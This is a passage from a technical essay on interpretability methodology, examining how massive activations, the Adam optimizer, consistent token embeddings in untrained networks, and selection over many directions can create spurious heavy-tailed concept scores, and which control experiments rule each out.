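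Suppose the detector's direction has a component of 0.01 in the dimension of LLaMA2-7B's massive activation. The activation then adds about 25.6 to the first token's score in every text, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A "dog" token that scores 4 doesn't affect the maximum, so max pooling gives nearly the same result for every text and the detector fails on validation data. A detector that works well on held-out inputs, including ones without the concept, can't have this problem in its most extreme form.

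Massive activations are easier to mistake for evidence of a concept when they appear in only some inputs. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has a massive activation. Suppose a researcher drops first tokens and compares angry comments, which mostly end in full stops, with calm ones, which mostly don't. If the activation at the full stop is 800 and the detector's direction has a component of 0.01 in that dimension, the activation adds 8 to the score. Each comment's highest score would then separate the two groups very well, but the detector would be responding to punctuation.

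A concept vector built by averaging can have a component much larger than 0.01 in such a coordinate. Suppose one in 200 positive tokens is a first token with a value of 2,557 in that coordinate, and the other tokens have values near zero there. The average of the positive vectors is then about 12.8 in that coordinate. If the average is about 0.1 in all the others, dividing the vector by its length gives the massive coordinate a component of 0.89. Two concept vectors built this way would have a cosine similarity (the dot product of their unit vectors) of about 0.8 even if their other coordinates had nothing in common. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), cited by Sun, Chen and colleagues, found that a few coordinates in GPT-2 dominate standard measures of similarity in this way.

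### What the usual precautions can rule out

Centring (subtracting the average vector of all tokens) removes the shared 12.8 from a concept vector computed from averages. The first token still stands out, because centring lowers every token's value by the same amount, from 2,557 to 2,544 for the first token and from 0 to −12.8 for the others.

Centring does not guarantee a clean concept vector either. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative tokens at random and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Each group should contain about five first tokens, but the two counts will typically differ by about three by chance. That difference shifts the massive coordinate by about 8, far more than a real concept is likely to shift any ordinary coordinate. Drawing equal numbers of first tokens for the two groups avoids the problem.

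Centring first tokens separately, with their own average, works better because it removes the constant and leaves only the variation of ±141. For a direction with a component of 0.01, that variation contributes ±1.4 to the score, which is still several times the typical score along a random direction.

Normalizing can mean two things. One is dividing each token's vector by its length. The token with values of 2,600 and −1,500 has a length of about 3,000. With a component of 0.01, the larger value then adds only 0.009 to the score. A "dog" token with a raw score of 4 and a length of 12.8 would score 0.31, so the contamination no longer matters. But with a component of 0.89, the first token scores 0.77 and again ranks highest. Dividing by length also shrinks any real signal on a token with a massive activation. If a text mentions dogs only in its first word, "Dogs", a raw score of 4 on that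 word shrinks to about 0.001.

The other kind of normalizing divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens. If one token in 200 carries the massive activation, its value after centring and division is about 14, whether it started at 2,000 or 20,000. If the concept vector has a component of 0.01 along that coordinate, this adds a harmless 0.14 to the dot product, but a component of 0.3 adds 4.2. Both kinds therefore protect well against a small stray component but poorly when the concept vector already points along the massive coordinate.

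One way to check for contamination is to look at which tokens have the highest scores. If they are mostly first tokens, full stops or patches of plain background, contamination is the likely explanation. If they are scattered over words or patches that show the concept, contamination is much less likely. The check is weaker in models such as Falcon-7B, where content words can have massive activations. It can also mislead when the concept tends to come first in a text, as a greeting does.

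A more direct test is to set the concept vector to zero at the known massive coordinates and recompute the scores. If the same tokens still score highest and the detector works as well as before, those coordinates weren't responsible for either result.

This does not remove what attention has already copied from a sink to other tokens. Suppose a head's constant output v\*, after W_O, has a dot product of 2 with the concept vector. A token that gives the sink 90% of its attention gains 1.8 in its concept score, and one that gives it 40% gains 0.8. The first token scores higher because the head had little else to attend to. Its position and coordinates look normal, so only a comparison with many similar inputs that lack the concept would reveal such false positives.

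## Can heavy tails arise without a learned concept?

Even if a model has learned no concept, the training algorithm, the data, or the way researchers choose directions to study can produce a long upper tail. Each of these causes requires a different control, so an experiment that rules out one may not rule out the others.

### Why single coordinates should not stand out

Tim Dettmers found that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why such values appear in individual coordinates.

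A transformer's components read from and write to the residual stream through matrices. If we rotate every residual-stream vector and adjust those matrices to match, the coordinates change but the model's output stays the same. This is exact only if the rescaling step treats all coordinates alike. The architecture therefore doesn't favor the coordinates over any other directions. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 20 should typically add only about 20/√1,280 ≈ 0.56 to each of them.

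If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates of one token's vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis in a model with 200 million parameters and found values far above 3. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. When the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

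Kurtosis across coordinates tests whether large values line up with individual coordinates, so a kurtosis of 3 does not rule out that large activations distort a concept score. For example, one LLaMA2-7B token has an activation of 2,600 in one coordinate and −1,500 in another. A random rotation spreads these over all 4,096 coordinates, leaving values typically about 47 in size, and lowers the kurtosis from about 2,560 to 3. The vector's length is still about 3,000, and if we apply the same rotation to the concept vector, every concept score stays the same.

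### How the optimizer can favour some coordinates

Elhage and colleagues tested several possible causes of the heavy tails. When they replaced the usual rescaling step with one that has a single learned scale for all coordinates, the tails stayed as heavy or became slightly heavier. They also considered rounding errors, which could make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model changed its loss far less than training with a different random seed did.

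They then trained two models with fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers still computed in shared coordinates. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the layers' shared coordinates. The other model used a different rotation for every read and write, and only small tails remained. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one. Outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers work in the same coordinates, and they were not necessary for reaching this loss.

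That left the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights using gradients (how the loss changes with each weight). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights directly against the gradient, so rotating the coordinates only rotates the step. Adam, the standard choice for transformers, divides each weight's average gradient by that weight's typical gradient size, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates.

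Suppose one direction has a steady gradient of 0.01, and a perpendicular direction has a gradient that flips randomly between 1 and −1. If both directions lie along coordinate axes, Adam divides the steady gradient by 0.01 and takes a full-size step each time. If both lie at 45 degrees to the axes, each coordinate's gradient mixes the two, so Adam divides by about 0.71 and average progress along the steady direction drops to 1.4% of a full step. SGD makes the same progress along the steady direction in both cases. Under Adam, a steady feature could therefore grow much faster if it has a coordinate to itself.

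This example shows a possible cause but doesn't establish it. Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer but had not tried another. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a later LessWrong post, reproduces the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and finds none in models trained with SGD. Caples, one of the researchers, explained in a comment that Adam collects statistics for each coordinate, but he left open how this makes features line up with coordinates. He also guessed that the outliers would persist if training switched from Adam to SGD halfway, because nothing in SGD works against them.

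The result makes it much more plausible that Adam causes the outliers, at least in small models. A fair comparison still needs models that predict text equally well, since a model that has learned less might have fewer outliers for that reason alone.

### Does removing the outliers cost performance?

Outliers interfere with quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, so developers want to remove them. Four bits allow 16 levels. If those levels are spaced evenly from −2,600 to 2,600, they are about 350 apart, and 0.1 and 0.2 round to the same level.

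Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with three changes. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that evens out update sizes across the directions of a weight matrix instead of across single weights. They used one scale for all coordinates in the rescaling step, and they added a learned projection after the token embeddings (the starting vectors) to spread out large values.

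The model trained with all three changes had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. When compressed to four bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5. The changes added a 2% training overhead. These results extend the case against Adam to a much larger model, but they don't isolate the optimizer's effect because the three changes were made together. The benchmark gap reflects how well the models perform after compression, so it doesn't show which was better before.

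*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers help a model control the rescaling step, because a very large value shrinks everything else in the vector. One of its remedies adds learned scales to that step. In a model with 24 billion parameters, outliers surged during the first 10% of training and then faded, possibly because the learned scales had taken over their role. Another remedy, a gate on the rescaled vector, prevented even the early surge. When compressed to four bits, the gated model lost 1.23 points and the model with learned scales lost 2.76.

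The two explanations are compatible. Rescaling makes a huge value useful to a model, and Adam may explain why that value ends up in one coordinate.

Some methods can remove outliers without hurting performance. The rotated models in Elhage and colleagues' experiment performed no worse, and the gated attention heads described earlier improved text prediction. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports that a modified softmax, which other researchers proposed in 2023, did not work for models that predict the next token, and adapts the method to work for them. A model that performs equally well without outliers does not need them to represent its concepts. But it could still represent the same information in a direction spread over many coordinates, so the comparison doesn't prove that the original values were meaningless.

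### Rare words in a network that has learned nothing

Changing the optimizer does not remove heavy tails that come from the data. Before training, a language model assigns each word a random vector, but the vector is the same every time the word appears. This consistency is enough to produce a convincing concept detector.

Suppose 20 dog words have random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions. The average of these vectors points slightly towards each of them. Along that direction, dog words score about 0.22, while unrelated words score about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.036. Dog words therefore score about six standard deviations above unrelated words, even though the network has learned nothing.

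The overlap in the bulk also appears without a learned concept. If people label whole phrases about dogs, and one token in five is a dog word, the other four are words such as "the" and "ran", which score like any other text. So 20% of the in-concept scores form a separate upper tail, and the rest look like noise. A word outside the original 20, such as "poodle", would also score like noise, whereas a trained model should score it higher. Testing on words that were absent when the researchers fitted the vector is therefore a simple way to distinguish a concept from a word list.

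Images behave similarly because a vision transformer begins with a linear map of each patch's pixels. Even a random map usually preserves the difference between a red patch and a grey one. If 5% of patches score 1 along a "red" direction and the rest score 0, the skew of the scores is 4.1. Goldberg and colleagues include a supplementary test on CLEVR, using computer-generated pictures that each contain a single red, green or blue object. An untrained network might do well on these colours.

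The activation function itself adds skew. A ReLU neuron with normally distributed input has an output skew of 1.64 before any training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how much the data alone can produce. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained SAEs on the models as they were before training, and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of these copies kept the original embeddings and others did not.

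They also ran a control that should fail, keeping the trained weights but feeding the model fresh random noise for each token, so the same word had a different vector every time it appeared.

A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, then used them to distinguish examples with the correct tokens marked from examples with the wrong tokens marked. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for trained and randomized models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Common measures of how well an SAE reconstructs its input gave similar results. In the smallest models, the explanation scores did differ between trained and randomized versions.

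The contrast with the noise control indicates that giving each word a consistent vector was enough to produce features that a language model could explain, even when every weight was random. The random copies with realistic weight sizes also resembled the trained model more than the original model did before training, so a random-weight control should match the sizes of the trained weights.

Token entropy did separate the models. It measures how widely a feature's activation is spread over words. A feature that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on 32 words has 5 bits.

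| Network | Explanation score in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above guessing | Rises with depth |
| Randomized | Similar to trained | Generally low, no rise with depth |
| Trained, with noise as input | Close to guessing | High throughout |

High entropy alone is not evidence of a concept, because the noise control has it too. The trained model differs in that its features in later layers cover many words and can still be explained. Heap and colleagues call entropy only a rough measure of abstraction, and they don't claim that SAEs find no more in trained models than in random ones.

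They offer two possible reasons for the result. Text may already consist of sparse features, which random matrices preserve. If a vector is a mixture Dz of sparse features z, multiplying it by a matrix W gives WDz, another mixture of the same features. Random layers may also create sparsity. In a toy experiment, a random two-layer MLP gave outputs of similar sparsity whether its inputs were sparse mixtures or Gaussian noise.

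The main objection is that the overlap may not extend beyond large language models and ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by their explanation scores. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which SAEs recovered much more structure from trained models than from random ones. A chess concept such as a fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from a single token. Based on this contrast, I expect random networks to do best on concepts tied to particular words and worst on relations between words, but this needs a direct test.

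*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a related question, whether SAEs do better than random baselines. Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary tests what training the SAE adds. Testing what training the transformer adds is a separate comparison, between a trained transformer and a random one, and an SAE could pass either test and fail the other.

### Striking maxima by chance

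Noise alone can produce extreme scores if researchers search enough directions. Suppose scores along a direction that encodes no concept follow N(0,1). The chance that any of a million tokens scores above 6 is about one in 1,000. Across 10,000 such directions, there should be about ten scores above 6. Researchers who report only the ten highest-scoring directions will therefore appear to have found ten concepts.

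Choosing a direction by its results causes the same problem. Suppose 1,000 directions each classify 100 validation images by chance. The average accuracy is 50%, but the best direction will typically reach about 66%. On new images it will fall back to 50%. Goldberg and colleagues make similar choices when they match each concept to the best of 1,000 clusters in their unsupervised methods, and when they pick the best layer and threshold for every method on validation data. But they report F1 on separate test data, so lucky choices can't inflate the results in this way.

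A null test should repeat the whole search on data without a real effect. A researcher could shuffle the concept labels across images, choose the best cluster, layer and threshold again, and record the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, the score from the real labels should be higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. Comparing it with the score of a single shuffled direction would be too easy a test, because that direction was not selected as the best of many. Goldberg and colleagues met this standard in their search for aligned heads by choosing the best head again for every random direction.

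### Which control answers which objection

| Objection | Control | Use in tail-detection work |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum works because nearly all in-concept scores are high | Vary the tail fraction δ | Run by Goldberg and colleagues |
| The result comes from choosing among many options | Separate test data, or a repeated search with shuffled labels | Goldberg and colleagues used separate test data |
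| Any direction has a coherent top | Random directions, judged blind | Bolukbasi and colleagues ran it on BERT, without a detection test |
| A huge coordinate dominates the score | Remove that coordinate from the concept vector | Goldberg and colleagues centre and normalise, which helps only partly |
| Words or colours alone produce the tail | An untrained copy of the model, or unfamiliar words | Absent from Goldberg and colleagues' main experiments |

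Goldberg and colleagues' detection results are strong evidence against the first two objections. With linear separators in Llama, their detector reached an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, compared with 0.67 for mean pooling and 0.69 for asking the model whether the concept was present. For most concepts, F1 peaked when only the top 5–10% of in-concept scores passed the threshold. A detector with δ fixed at 10% still beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets, so the advantage doesn't depend on tuning δ for each concept. With SAE features, however, detection was about equally good over a range of tail fractions, perhaps because SAE training already removes most weak activations.

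The lack of an untrained control matters most for text. One dataset contains reviews of an Apple operating system, labelled by topic, and one review in the "download" category begins with the word "Download". A random vector for that word could detect the topic fairly well. Parts of an argument, such as counterclaims, are harder to identify from individual words. On student essays labelled with these parts, the detector reached an average F1 of 0.64 across all parts, compared with 0.55 for the best alternative.

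For images, the tail grows with depth, which is indirect evidence of learning. If raw colours and textures were enough, in-concept scores should already separate well from out-of-concept scores in the first layers. In Goldberg and colleagues' plots, the two overlap heavily there and separate later. Testing an untrained copy of the same model would show how much of the final separation arises without training.
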